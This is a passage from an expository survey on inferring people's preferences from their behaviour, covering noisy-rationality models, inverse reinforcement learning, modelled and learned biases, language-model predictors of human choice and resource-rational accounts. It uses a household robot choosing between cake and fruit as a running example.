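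| Model | Share of route distance predicted correctly | Trips predicted at least 90% correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Margin method | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann model of each turn | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy over routes | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Assuming that drivers take the fastest route already works quite well, because the destination rules out most roads. Allowing for noise improves the prediction, and the maximum-entropy model does best on both measures. The researchers had discarded about 30 per cent of the original trips because they were too short, went round in circles too much or had poor data, so the test may have left out some of the driving that looked least rational.

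### How people interpret each other

People constantly infer goals from actions, starting in infancy. Six-month-olds expect someone who has reached for an object to keep pursuing it, and older infants expect even a moving shape on a screen to take an efficient path to its goal. By the age of five, according to Liu and Spelke (2017), children work out what others believe and want by assuming that people plan their actions to get the most benefit for the least effort.

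Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether a mathematical version of this assumption could predict adults' judgements. In what they call inverse planning, the observer imagines how a nearly rational agent would pursue each possible goal, then uses Bayes' rule to find which goals best explain what the agent did. They model the agent with the Boltzmann formula, applied to movement through a maze in which every step carries a small penalty.

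In the first experiment, 16 people watched short animations of a dot moving through a maze. The researchers told them the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked places. Each animation stopped partway, and the viewers rated how likely each destination was. Their ratings depended on what the alien could have done as well as on what it did. If it walked around a solid wall, they thought it might be going to either of two places behind the wall. If the wall had a gap and the alien still walked around it, they thought one of these places was less likely, because the gap offered a shorter route to it.

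In a second experiment, 16 people saw longer paths and judged where the alien had been heading at an earlier moment. In the third, 23 people watched an alien make one or more trips, often with a detour through the same spot, and predicted how it would travel from a new starting point. Baker and colleagues compared the answers with four models that differed in the goals the alien could have. The table gives the correlation between each model and the average human judgement, where 1 is a perfect match.

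| The alien's goal in the model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed destination | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A destination that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A destination with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In each experiment, the best model matched people's judgements very closely. But the crude rule in the last row did almost as well in the first experiment, and fell far behind only when people had to predict a new route. All four models used the same nearly rational planner, so the experiments did not compare it with a planner that has biases. How well a model did depended on the range of goals it allowed.

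The fitted values of β show the same thing. In the first experiment, the model with one fixed destination worked best with a β of 0.5, and the model with a changeable destination with a β of 2. When an alien changed its mind, the fixed-destination model could account for the change only as erratic behaviour. A low β can therefore mean that the person is careless, or that the observer has left out some of the things the person might want.

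*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended the method to richer goals than reaching a place, modelling judgements about whether one agent is trying to help or hinder another. But agreement with human observers shows only how people interpret actions, not how often those interpretations are right. Baker and colleagues mention that people's intuitive physics is simpler than the physical world, and that their understanding of other people might be simplified too. They also suggest that humans may have evolved to navigate nearly optimally, which could make mazes unusually favourable to the rationality assumption.

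### The same formula without mistakes

Economists usually attribute variation in people's choices to factors the observer cannot see, so they were able to derive the Boltzmann formula without assuming that people make mistakes. Daniel McFadden derived it for single choices in 1973, and John Rust extended it to sequences of choices in 1987. This work grew into the field of dynamic discrete choice.

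Rawat and Rust set out the derivation. The reward for an action is r(s, a) + ε(a), where r(s, a) is the part the observer can model and ε(a) stands for everything else that affects the person at that moment. In the kitchen, ε might include a large lunch or a craving for something sweet. The person knows ε and chooses accordingly, while the observer knows only how it is distributed. If the ε for each action follows a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, with a spread of σ, and is independent of the others, the probability that action a turns out to be the best is

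exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σₐ′ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ)

This is the Boltzmann formula with β equal to 1/σ. A low β now means that the hidden reasons vary a lot, and β no longer measures how carefully the person chooses. In the kitchen example, cake is better by 0.85σ on average, but on three evenings in ten the hidden reasons make fruit the better choice.

Both explanations predict cake 70 per cent of the time, but they have opposite implications for a robot that wants to help. Let fruit be worth 0 and cake 0.85 on average, with β and σ both equal to 1. If the evenings of fruit are slips, the person gets an average of 0.7 × 0.85, or 0.59, by choosing for themselves. If they reflect hidden reasons, the average value of having the choice is

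σ ln(exp(Q(cake)/σ) + exp(Q(fruit)/σ)) = ln(7/3 + 1) ≈ 1.20

| Why the person sometimes takes fruit | Average value if the person chooses | Average value if the robot always serves cake |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Reasons the robot cannot see | 1.20 | 0.85 |

If the robot treats a choice made for hidden reasons as a slip, it would remove the fruit and make the person worse off. If it assumes there is a hidden reason when the person has only slipped, it would leave both foods in the house and miss a chance to help. The second mistake does less harm in this example, 0.26 an evening against 0.35, and it leaves the decision with the person.

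The explanations also make different predictions about planning ahead. Someone with changing reasons should be willing to go to some trouble to keep both foods in the house, because the choice is worth more to them than cake alone, whereas someone who slips would do better without the fruit. Ramachandran and Amir's model fits the explanation based on slips, since it calculates the value of each action as though the person will choose perfectly from then on. The later version of maximum-entropy IRL that Ziebart and colleagues published in 2010 has almost the same mathematics as Rust's model. Its usual interpretation is that people value some randomness in their own behaviour, but Rawat and Rust see no clear economic reason why they would.

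Hidden reasons are no easier to verify than slips. Economists use the Gumbel distribution largely because it gives a convenient formula, and for similar reasons they usually assume that ε at one moment is unrelated to ε at the next. That assumption fails when a hidden reason persists, as with a week-long cold or a new diet. Rawat and Rust also doubt that people are fully rational. They point out that humans do not play chess optimally, since a program can beat all of them.

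Even so, these models have made some impressive predictions. Rawat and Rust cite a 2006 study in which Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin estimated a model using only the control group of a field experiment. The model accurately predicted how the treatment group changed its behaviour. As with the Danish car tax, past behaviour alone would not have been enough to predict the change.

### Predicting routes in Google Maps

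The largest test of the approach so far is the Google Maps project mentioned earlier. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a reward function with 360 million parameters and compares the resulting routes with those of a system that used travel time and hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The new system's top-ranked route exactly matched the traveller's actual route 16 per cent more often for driving and 24 per cent more often for mopeds and other two-wheelers. For driving worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from about 43 per cent to 50 per cent.

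Inferring a reward function was essential at this scale because the road network has about 200 million segments, and a policy would have to specify which way to turn at every junction for every possible destination. With a reward function, Google can store one number for each connection between segments and use an ordinary route-finding program to plan any trip.

The team also compared assumptions about travellers in nine cities. With the same large reward function, the margin method matched 46.8 per cent of driving trips, the Boltzmann model 49.9 per cent and maximum entropy 50.1 per cent. The team's own method, which assumes that people weigh up all the possibilities for the next few turns and follow the best route after that, matched 50.3 per cent. Treating travellers as noisy therefore helped, but the form of the noise made little difference. The richness of the reward function mattered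 more, as the team's method matched 45.5 per cent with a simple reward function.

These results are strong evidence that near-rationality is useful for predicting routes, but weaker evidence that the reward function describes what travellers want. About half of the improvement in the nine cities came from adding a separate adjustment for every connection in the network. One of these adjustments concerned a road in Nottingham that the map wrongly marked as private because it has a gate, which is never closed. The model learned to give the gated stretch a large positive reward. Drivers presumably have no special liking for that stretch, but they knew the road was open, and the model represented that knowledge as a preference.

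The test conditions were also close to the training conditions. The training and test trips came from the same two weeks, and accuracy fell when the team applied a model from one region to another. All the trips came from people using the app's navigation, so some of the routes probably reflect the app's suggestions. The team removed trips that contained loops or were unusually long, but still expected the model to learn some rewards that "do not reflect users' true latent preferences".

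A good fit to past behaviour is easy to get. Rawat and Rust show that an observer can reproduce someone's choices perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often they take it. These rewards combine how much the person likes an action with how much they value its consequences. If the person in the kitchen sometimes takes fruit only to make the cake last longer, a robot using this method would infer that they like fruit. If the robot then started buying fresh cake every day, it would overestimate how often they would take fruit.

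This confusion does limited harm in a navigation app. A driver who dislikes a suggested route can take another, and Google could use that trip to correct the model. But if the household robot stopped buying fruit, the person could no longer choose it, and their later choices would not reveal the mistake.

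## The view that human biases should be modelled or learned

Evans and colleagues object that people's errors are systematic, so they don't cancel out as the robot collects more evidence, as random errors should. People can hold a false belief for years or give in to the same temptation every night. Their example is someone who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that treats errors as noise can predict this person's behaviour very well and still assign them a preference for smoking.

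More data only makes such a model more confident. If the person kept taking cake 70 per cent of the time, the robot's odds that they prefer cake would be about 30 to 1 after ten evenings and about 500 trillion to 1 after 100. If the person actually preferred fruit but found cake hard to resist, almost nothing the robot saw later could correct its mistake.

Some researchers want the robot to have a model of people's errors. Designers can write particular biases into the model by hand, or the robot can learn from data how people turn goals into actions. With either method, a robot that observes someone choosing cake on seven evenings and fruit on three could infer that the person wanted fruit and chose cake by mistake.

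### A preference that reverses with time

Temptation is the bias researchers have most often written into their models by hand. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but when the thirtieth day comes, some of them take the $100 immediately. The usual discount factor γ cannot produce this reversal, because delaying both payments by 30 days multiplies both values by the same number. Psychologists therefore often use hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of an outcome by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the strength of the discounting, so the first day of delay reduces the value much more than the thirty-first.

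Suppose k is 1 and delays are in days. Cake gives the person in the kitchen 6 units of enjoyment now and takes away 8 a day later, when they feel unwell and regret eating it. Fruit gives them 1 unit now.

| When the person compares the foods | Cake | Fruit | Preferred food |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the moment of choice | 6 − 8/2 = 2 | 1 | Cake |
| A day ahead | 6/2 − 8/3 = 0.33 | 1/2 = 0.5 | Fruit |
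| Without discounting | 6 − 8 = −2 | 1 | Fruit |

If this person also chooses with Boltzmann noise, with a β of 0.85, they take cake 70 per cent of the time, just like someone who simply prefers cake. A robot that knew β but left out the discounting would conclude that cake is worth 1 more to them than fruit, when it is actually worth 3 less without discounting.

If both had to choose a day ahead, the tempted person would choose cake only about 46 per cent of the time, while someone who simply prefers cake would still choose it about 70 per cent of the time, as long as that person discounted little over a single day. A robot that could compare a person's weekly shopping order with what they eat would have some evidence about which kind of person it was serving.

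People also differ in whether they foresee their own temptation. Economists call someone naive if they expect to keep to today's plan, and sophisticated if they correctly predict that they won't. A naive person plans to have fruit tomorrow, leaves the cake on the counter and eats it. A sophisticated person foresees this and may not buy the cake. According to the table, fruit tomorrow is worth 0.17 more to them than cake tomorrow, so they would go to only a little trouble to keep cake out of the house.

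### Inferring preferences, beliefs and temptation together

Evans and colleagues built these ideas into the program that inferred that the diner probably liked the café best, despite choosing it less often. The diner moves around a small grid of streets with two branches of a doughnut shop, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. Each place has an immediate value and a delayed one, so doughnuts can be tempting up close but disappointing afterwards.

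In one case, a diner called Alice takes the shortest route to the café, which passes a doughnut shop, and stops there instead. If she had wanted doughnuts from the start, she could have gone to the shop's other branch, which was closer. The program can explain her path by a lot of random noise or by naive planning. If she is naive, she must value the café more than doughnuts, or she would not have set out for it, but not by enough to resist them. Another diner, Beth, takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop, as a sophisticated planner would.

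The program describes each possible person by their values for the restaurants, their beliefs about which ones are open, the type and strength of their discounting, and how noisily they choose. It calculates the probability of the observed path for every combination on a grid of settings, then applies Bayes' rule. The conclusions about one part depend on those about another. If the noodle shop is closed and Beth may not know this, another explanation for her detour is that she was on her way to buy noodles. The higher the probability the program assigns to her thinking the shop was open, the higher the probability it must assign to her liking noodles.

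The researchers ran three experiments to test whether these explanations match ordinary human judgement. In the first, 120 people saw either Alice's or Beth's path after two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. In the second, 31 people wrote explanations of Alice's path and 40 of Beth's. These participants did not see the earlier trips and were not told that the diner knew which restaurants were open. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The program also rated temptation lower, because temptation explains these paths only within a narrow range of values.

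The third experiment tested the reversal. Fifty people saw the same three trips as the program, and 27 of them (54 per cent) thought the diner preferred the café, close to the program's probability of 0.59. A majority that small could easily be chance, but the result does show that many people don't just count choices when they judge what someone wants. None of the experiments shows that the judgements were correct, because the diners were imaginary and had no preferences to check. Evans and colleagues say that finding a standard other than human opinion is a priority.

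### People who misjudge how the world moves

Many mistakes come from a wrong idea of what an action will do. A driver skids on an icy road because the car turns less than they expected, not because they wanted to skid. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, treat such actions as nearly optimal in the world as the person imagines it. Their program is designed to infer that imagined world, which they call the person's internal dynamics.

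The program begins with tasks whose goals it knows. It searches for beliefs about the effects of actions that would make the person's behaviour sensible, using the Boltzmann formula to allow for some noise. It can then use those beliefs to interpret what the person does when the goal is unknown. Reddy and colleagues found that inferring beliefs and goals at the same time, though possible in principle, usually made the correct beliefs too hard to learn.

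A single known task is not enough either. If the program has only seen someone trying to reach one place, it can explain everything they do by supposing they believe every action leads there. Several tasks with different goals rule this out, because the same beliefs have to explain all of them. Assuming that the person's beliefs are fairly close to the truth also helps. In a simulated grid world, an ordinary IRL program failed to learn the goals of a person with false beliefs, but learned them accurately once it had the inferred beliefs. A rival method that estimated goals and beliefs together did better than guessing but much worse than the IRL program with the inferred beliefs.

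Reddy and colleagues also tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. From their play, the program inferred that they were acting as if the game ran more slowly than it did. It then worked out where each player expected a thruster to take the craft and chose the action that would take it there. With this help, the players' rate of successful landings rose significantly and they crashed less often. Their average agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

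This is good evidence that the inferred beliefs were useful, but weaker evidence that the players held them. Someone who understood the game perfectly but reacted too slowly might play much the same way. Reddy and colleagues make the related point that people may know how the world works and still plan with a simpler version because the real one is too hard to think through. The beliefs in their models of continuous motion had at most seven adjustable numbers, so the method has not yet dealt with anything as varied as a person's beliefs about their own home.

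In the kitchen, the robot would first need to observe the person when it knew what they wanted. If they were making a fruit salad for a guest and went out to buy fruit while there was plenty behind the bread bin, the robot could infer that they hadn't noticed it. It would then have a reason not to conclude from that evening's cake that they preferred cake to fruit.

### Learning the planner instead of listing biases

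One objection to writing in biases by hand is that there are too many of them. Besides giving in to temptation and holding false beliefs, people plan only a short way ahead, misjudge probabilities and give too much weight to recent events. The simulation study *Human irrationality* (2021) includes optimists who take risks that a rational person would avoid. A person may have several of these biases at once, and different ones in different situations.

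A model that assumes the wrong bias can be as misleading as one that assumes no bias at all. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated how long the work would take. A program that modelled only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and an assistant that relied on this inference might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

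Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner, the process that turns a person's goals into actions, without specifying its biases in advance. They represented it with a value iteration network, a neural network whose structure imitates a standard planning calculation. Given a map and a reward function, the network predicts what the person would do. Because every step in the network is differentiable, the program can also infer the reward function by adjusting it until the predicted actions match the observed ones.

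Learning still requires assumptions, because if the planner can be anything, any behaviour is compatible with any goal. Shah and colleagues assume throughout that the person plans in the same way in similar tasks. They admit that this is a strong assumption, since people may have different biases in different parts of their lives. The assumption is also not sufficient, because someone who likes cake and chooses perfectly behaves exactly like someone who dislikes cake and always makes the worst choice. Each of their two algorithms therefore needs additional information to exclude the second possibility.

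Algorithm 1 is given the person's goals for some tasks. It trains the network on these tasks, then keeps the network fixed while it infers the goals in the remaining ones. Algorithm 2 is given no goals and assumes instead that the person is close to optimal. It first trains the network on simulated optimal behaviour, uses the network to make an initial estimate of the rewards, and then adjusts the network and the estimate together to fit what the person did.

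The researchers tested both algorithms on 12 simulated people moving around small maps. One planned perfectly and five had a bias: two kinds of hyperbolic discounting, short-sightedness, overconfidence and underconfidence. The other six were noisy versions of the same planners. The researchers scored each method by how much of the best possible reward a robot would earn for the person if it planned perfectly using the inferred goals.

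| Method | Six people without noise | Six people with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann noise | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Algorithm 1, with some known goals | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Algorithm 2, assuming near-optimality | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact calculation that assumes perfect planning | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

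Learning the planner gave better results on average than assuming one. But Algorithm 1 had known goals for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples, which is far more than a household robot would probably have. The last row also shows how much reward was lost by using a neural network. When the simulated people made no random errors, an exact planning calculation recovered about 96 per cent of the reward, even though it ignored the biases that five of the six people had. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using a network was much larger than the gain from learning the biases, and recommended a middle ground between learning from data and building in known biases.

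Their test probably understates the harm from systematic biases. A simulated person who takes an odd route but ends up at the best square on the map still shows the robot which square that is, so the robot can go straight there. The behaviour of the smoker who never manages to quit doesn't show that quitting is the goal.

### Models of human choice at scale

In 2019, Shah and colleagues had to simulate human choices because no large collection of real ones existed in a suitable form. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, have since assembled one of 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. They wrote out every experiment in ordinary language and used the text to train Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama, to predict what each participant did next.

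Binz and colleagues measured the average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what people did. For participants not in the training data, Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments 0.56. The table converts these scores and those from three harder tests into the typical probability each model gave to a person's actual response.

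| Test | Centaur | Original Llama | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A familiar task with a third option added | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 19% | 15% | None available |

Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where they could be compared. This weakens the objection about the number of biases, because nobody gave Centaur a list of them. Other recent work also avoids hand-written lists. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) describes a model that was built from the statistics of everyday tasks and predicted choices in 15 experiments better than established psychological models did. Another approach derives biases from people's limited time and memory.

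Centaur can also help researchers find rules that people can understand. In one experiment, participants chose between two products using ratings from four experts. The language model DeepSeek-R1 suggested that participants were picking the product with more positive ratings and using the best expert to break ties. Binz and colleagues then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but this rule did not. In all of them, the participant had followed a better expert against the majority. A weighted average of the two considerations, used in place of the strict rule, fitted the data about as well as Centaur. So designers may not have to think of every bias themselves before writing it into a robot's model.

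A model like Centaur could supply the part of Bayes' rule that needs a rationality assumption. The robot's designers could describe the kitchen twice, once with a person who prefers cake and once with a person who prefers fruit, and ask the model how often each would take the cake. But Binz and colleagues tested predictions of choices, not inferences about goals. Their data come mostly from laboratory tasks and overrepresent people from rich Western countries. The data also include little about individual differences, so the model may describe how people usually handle temptation but not how this person does.

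### What language models expect of people

Ordinary language models are trained on a great deal of writing about human weakness. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested whether the leading models of 2024 allow for that weakness without special training. They asked the models to predict which of two gambles people would choose in 9,831 problems that real people had answered. A fully rational person, in the researchers' simple sense, always takes the gamble with the higher average payoff.

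When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with this rule, compared with only 0.48 for people's actual choices. More capable models generally predicted that people would be more rational. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

Liu and colleagues also tested inferences in the other direction, from choices to preferences. The language models ranked 47 decisions about sweets by how strongly each suggested a liking for a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.95 with that of a rational model of the chooser and at 0.97 with people's ranking. People also expect others to be more rational than they really are, so a language model that interprets behaviour as a human observer would can make the same mistakes. The researchers suggest that training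 on human ratings may encourage this, since raters might reward responses that fit their expectations of people.

Most later studies have examined the choices language models make themselves, which are only indirect evidence of how the models expect people to choose. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs, where people make errors. According to *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models that reason before answering maximise their expected gains unless the instructions say otherwise.

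In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 models a choice between ordinary and expensive versions of products in about 140,000 trials. As people do, the models chose the expensive version more often when the purchase was described as a treat or a pleasure than when it was described as practical. The models' rate more than doubled. According to the theory the researchers were testing, people do this because a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price. The models showed both changes in only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and description, so their choices usually shifted for different reasons.

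Larger models are not reliably better at imitating people either. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found that the small GPT-4.1-Nano imitated people's online security habits better than the full GPT-4.1, possibly because larger models give answers that are too sensible. A household robot that used a general-purpose language model to interpret why someone ate cake on seven evenings would probably need to be told about temptation or trained on how people really behave.

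### Separate estimates of desires and beliefs

Centaur predicts what a person will do without separately estimating what they want and what they believe. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) built a network that estimates the two separately. Its input is the walks of simulated pedestrians between 24 places, such as classrooms and places to eat. It uses each pedestrian's earlier walks to estimate how much they like each place and which places they wrongly think are closed. It then predicts where the pedestrian is going using only these two estimates and the current walk, so a researcher can change one estimate and see how the prediction changes.

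The team trained the network on 2,040 walks by 15 simulated pedestrians and compared it with a Bayesian inverse planner, the method that Baker and colleagues had used for the alien in the maze. The planner had the advantage of a correct built-in assumption that the pedestrians took nearly the shortest route. Given half of a walk, the network identified the destination 36.3 per cent of the time and the planner 34.8 per cent. With the whole walk, the figures were 55.6 and 93.1 per cent. As in the experiments by Shah and colleagues, an exact calculation with the correct assumption was much better than a learned one once there was enough evidence.

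The network estimated desires better than beliefs. It scored 33.3 per cent at detecting places that a pedestrian wrongly thought were closed, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. When the researchers replaced a pedestrian's estimated desires with a strong desire for another kind of activity, the predicted probability of going somewhere suitable for it rose by about 34 percentage points. When they specified that the pedestrian believed the actual destination was closed, the predicted probability of going there fell by only 1.5 points, or 2.4 points for pedestrians absent from the training data.

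Doering and colleagues also removed the part of the network that estimates beliefs, and it still predicted destinations almost as accurately. During training, the full network had become worse at detecting false beliefs while it became better at predicting destinations. Accurate prediction evidently did not require an accurate account of the pedestrians' beliefs.

This approach also relies on more than behaviour. The network learned from simulated walks, each labelled with the pedestrian's correct desires and beliefs, and nobody could supply such labels for real people. The simulated pedestrians were also designed to be roughly rational, in that they walked almost directly to wherever they had decided to go. Their only systematic errors were false beliefs of a kind the researchers had chosen in advance. Doering and colleagues do not claim that a program could recover desires and beliefs from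 behaviour without such labels.

### Which choices were mistakes

A robot could therefore predict a person's choices very well without knowing which of them were mistakes. In an extreme example, Shah and colleagues ran a version of Algorithm 2 that did not start from near-optimal behaviour. In new maps, it predicted 72.4 per cent of the perfect planner's actions, more than any other method they tried, but a robot using its inferred goals would have earned only 2.6 per cent of the possible reward. The exact calculation predicted just 25.7 per cent of the actions, but its inferred goals would have earned 98.1 per cent of the reward. This version of Algorithm 2 had found a planner and goals that together fitted the behaviour, but the goals were almost useless on their own.

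Critics of the newer models make a similar point. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur predicts human behaviour well but questions whether this makes it a theory of how people think. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) distinguishes between predicting a decision, giving a plausible reason for it and identifying what caused it. The same choices between gambles could result from a dislike of risk, a dislike of losses, inattention, a rule of thumb or chance. Wang argues that anyone who claims to have explained a decision should name a particular cause and provide evidence that would have been different if the cause were something else.

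Such evidence is sometimes easy to get. Pointing out the fruit should change the choice of someone who hadn't noticed it, while hiding the cake should have more effect on someone who is giving in to temptation. Even a model with its biases written in by hand can only show which of these experiments would be informative, so someone still has to run them.

However, knowing the cause does not fully settle what counts as a mistake. In the discounting example, the person prefers fruit a day ahead and cake at the moment of choice. With enough observations, a robot could predict exactly when the preference reverses. Evans and colleagues' program treats the values without discounting as what the person really wants, which makes the cake a mistake. But the designers chose this interpretation, and Armstrong and Mindermann have proved that behaviour alone cannot justify one division between goals and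 errors over another. Someone else might say that the person knows how they will feel tomorrow and thinks the cake is worth it. If the robot hides the cake, it overrides the person's preference in the kitchen in favour of the one they had when they planned the meal.

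## The view that people are rational within their limits

A list of human biases describes how people go wrong but doesn't explain why. Some psychologists and computer scientists think the biases have a common explanation, which is that people have limited time, memory and attention and make good use of what they have. If so, researchers can predict people's errors without listing the biases one by one. They can specify what a mind is able to do and how much time and effort each mental step takes, then work out the best way for such a mind to decide and what errors it would make. This approach applies Russell's bounded optimality to people, treating the human brain as the machine.

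A robot that takes this view looks for goals that would make seven evenings of cake a sensible result for someone with this person's limits. The person may prefer cake and see no point in thinking about it for long, or they may prefer fruit but often fail to think of it.

### Errors that follow from limits

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define a resource-rational person as someone who decides by whichever rule of thumb, h, maximises

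E[value of the result given h] − E[cost of using h]

The cost covers the time and mental effort that h takes, valued by what else the person could have done with them. This resembles metalevel rationality, but the person never has to solve the formula. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution, childhood development and learning have already produced good rules for most decisions, so the person only has to follow one.

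The formula can explain why people in the experiments that Simon described guessed each symbol about as often as it appeared. Lieder and Griffiths cite a 2014 analysis by Edward Vul and colleagues, who calculated how many times someone should imagine the outcome of a choice before making it. Once is best if acting takes no more than three times as long as imagining. A person who imagines the outcome only once will choose each option about as often as it turns out to be the better one. When more is at stake, people should imagine the outcome more times. In experiments, people do choose the better option more consistently when they can earn more money by doing so.

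Suppose that a person in the kitchen imagines eating cake and fruit, and cake seems nicer 70 per cent of the time. If they imagine it once, they take cake on 70 per cent of evenings. Imagining it three times and going with the majority raises this to 78 per cent, and eleven times raises it to 92 per cent. A hurried cake-lover should therefore choose cake more consistently when ordering desserts for a whole month, whereas someone who gives in to temptation in the kitchen should choose it less often.

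Limits may also explain anchoring, people's tendency to keep their estimates of a quantity too close to whatever number they started from. Suppose people adjust their first guess in small steps and each step takes time. The best policy is then to stop early, which leaves the estimate too close to the starting point. This account predicts that the bias will grow as the penalty for taking time rises and shrink as the penalty for errors rises. Lieder reports in *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, a summary of his doctoral dissertation, that two experiments confirmed both predictions.

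In *Computational Rationality* (2014), Lewis, Howes and Singh apply bounded optimality to psychology in much the same way. In their account, a theory of someone's behaviour has to specify the machine, the environments to which it has adapted, and a utility function. Together these determine the best program, and hence the behaviour. An observer who wants to infer the utility function has to work backwards from the behaviour. Samuel Gershman, Eric Horvitz and Joshua Tenenbaum also used the name "computational rationality" in a 2015 article about ideas common to the study of brains, minds and machines.

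### The driver who ignores ice

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, tested whether an observer could work out from people's actions what they tend to overlook. They started from Mark Ho and colleagues' 2022 theory of value-guided construal, according to which people plan with a simplified picture of their situation, called a construal, that contains only some of the objects in it. A driver who wants to overtake has to think about the car in front and any car in the passing lane, but can leave out a car parked at the roadside, because including it would take effort and would not change the plan.

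Let C be the set of objects that the driver considers and s the actual situation. The value of planning with C is

V(s, π_C) − |C|

Here π_C is the plan that would be best if the objects in C were the only ones there, and V is what this plan can be expected to achieve in the real situation. The number of objects, |C|, stands for the effort of keeping them in mind. Banerjee and colleagues add a bias term, H(C), for habits of attention that have nothing to do with an object's importance in this situation. The probability that the driver plans with C is then proportional to

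exp(V(s, π_C) − |C| + H(C))

Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota might have a positive weight for ice in H, while someone from southern California might have a negative one.

The simulated driver moves along a small grid with patches of ice, traffic cones and parked cars. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a cone loses 10, and hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the trip. On ice, the car slips sideways 40 per cent of the time. A driver who considers everything avoids both patches of ice. With a weight of −10 for ice, the driver crosses the first patch and avoids the second, and with a weight of −100, the driver crosses both and risks sliding into the parked cars. An observer who assumed that the driver had seen everything might conclude that they enjoyed driving on ice or didn't mind a crash.

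Attention-aware inverse planning picks the weights that make the driver's observed routes most probable. For each possible set of weights, the observer's program calculates how likely the driver is to consider each set of objects and how likely the driver would then be to take the observed route. It adds up the results over all the sets of objects to get the overall probability of the route.

Banerjee and colleagues tried this on 1,000 simulated drivers, each with random weights between −50 and 50 for ice, cones and parked cars. Every driver made 125 trips across 25 scenarios. The program estimated the weights for ice and cones well, but those for parked cars less accurately. A habit of ignoring something dangerous seldom affects behaviour, because the danger outweighs the habit. Suppose noticing a parked car improves the expected result by 100 points and noticing a cone improves it by 10.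 A driver with a weight of −50 for both would still notice the car almost every time, but would hardly ever notice the cone. A weight of +50 for the car would produce the same driving, so the observer could not tell the two weights apart.

Banerjee and colleagues also gave an ordinary IRL program 100 trips by a driver who ignored ice. They supplied the true rewards and let the program add bonuses for driving on ice and fit the driver's noise and discount factor. The original driver had crossed two patches of ice about equally often, but the best-fitting IRL driver largely avoided one of them, drove more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The researchers picked this scenario to show that such a failure is possible, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is. If Rawat and Rust are right, a more flexible reward function could have matched the driver's choices, but only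 by describing someone who liked certain patches of ice.

For a more realistic test, the team took ten traffic scenes from recordings published by the robotaxi company Waymo. In many of them, a driver had to merge, change lanes or give way. A program drove one car, and the other vehicles moved as they had in the recordings. On each trip, the program paid attention to only one other vehicle. Three weights, based on where the other vehicles were and how they were moving, influenced the choice of vehicle. The observer's program reliably estimated the weights of 215 simulated drivers from 12 minutes of driving.

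The drivers in all of these tests were simulated. The observer's program was given the rewards and the correct model of how the drivers chose what to consider. It inferred biases from known goals, whereas the robot in the kitchen has to infer the goals. Banerjee and colleagues suggest inferring both together as a next step. The bias term also brings back some of the work this approach was meant to avoid, because the researchers had to decide in advance which habits of attention it could include.

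The model gives a new reading of the ten evenings. Suppose the cake is in plain view, so the person always considers it, and the fruit is behind the bread bin. They take the fruit whenever they think of it, which happens on three evenings in ten. If fruit is better than cake by d, considering it costs 1, and their bias towards noticing it is h, then

d − 1 + h = ln(3/7) ≈ −0.85

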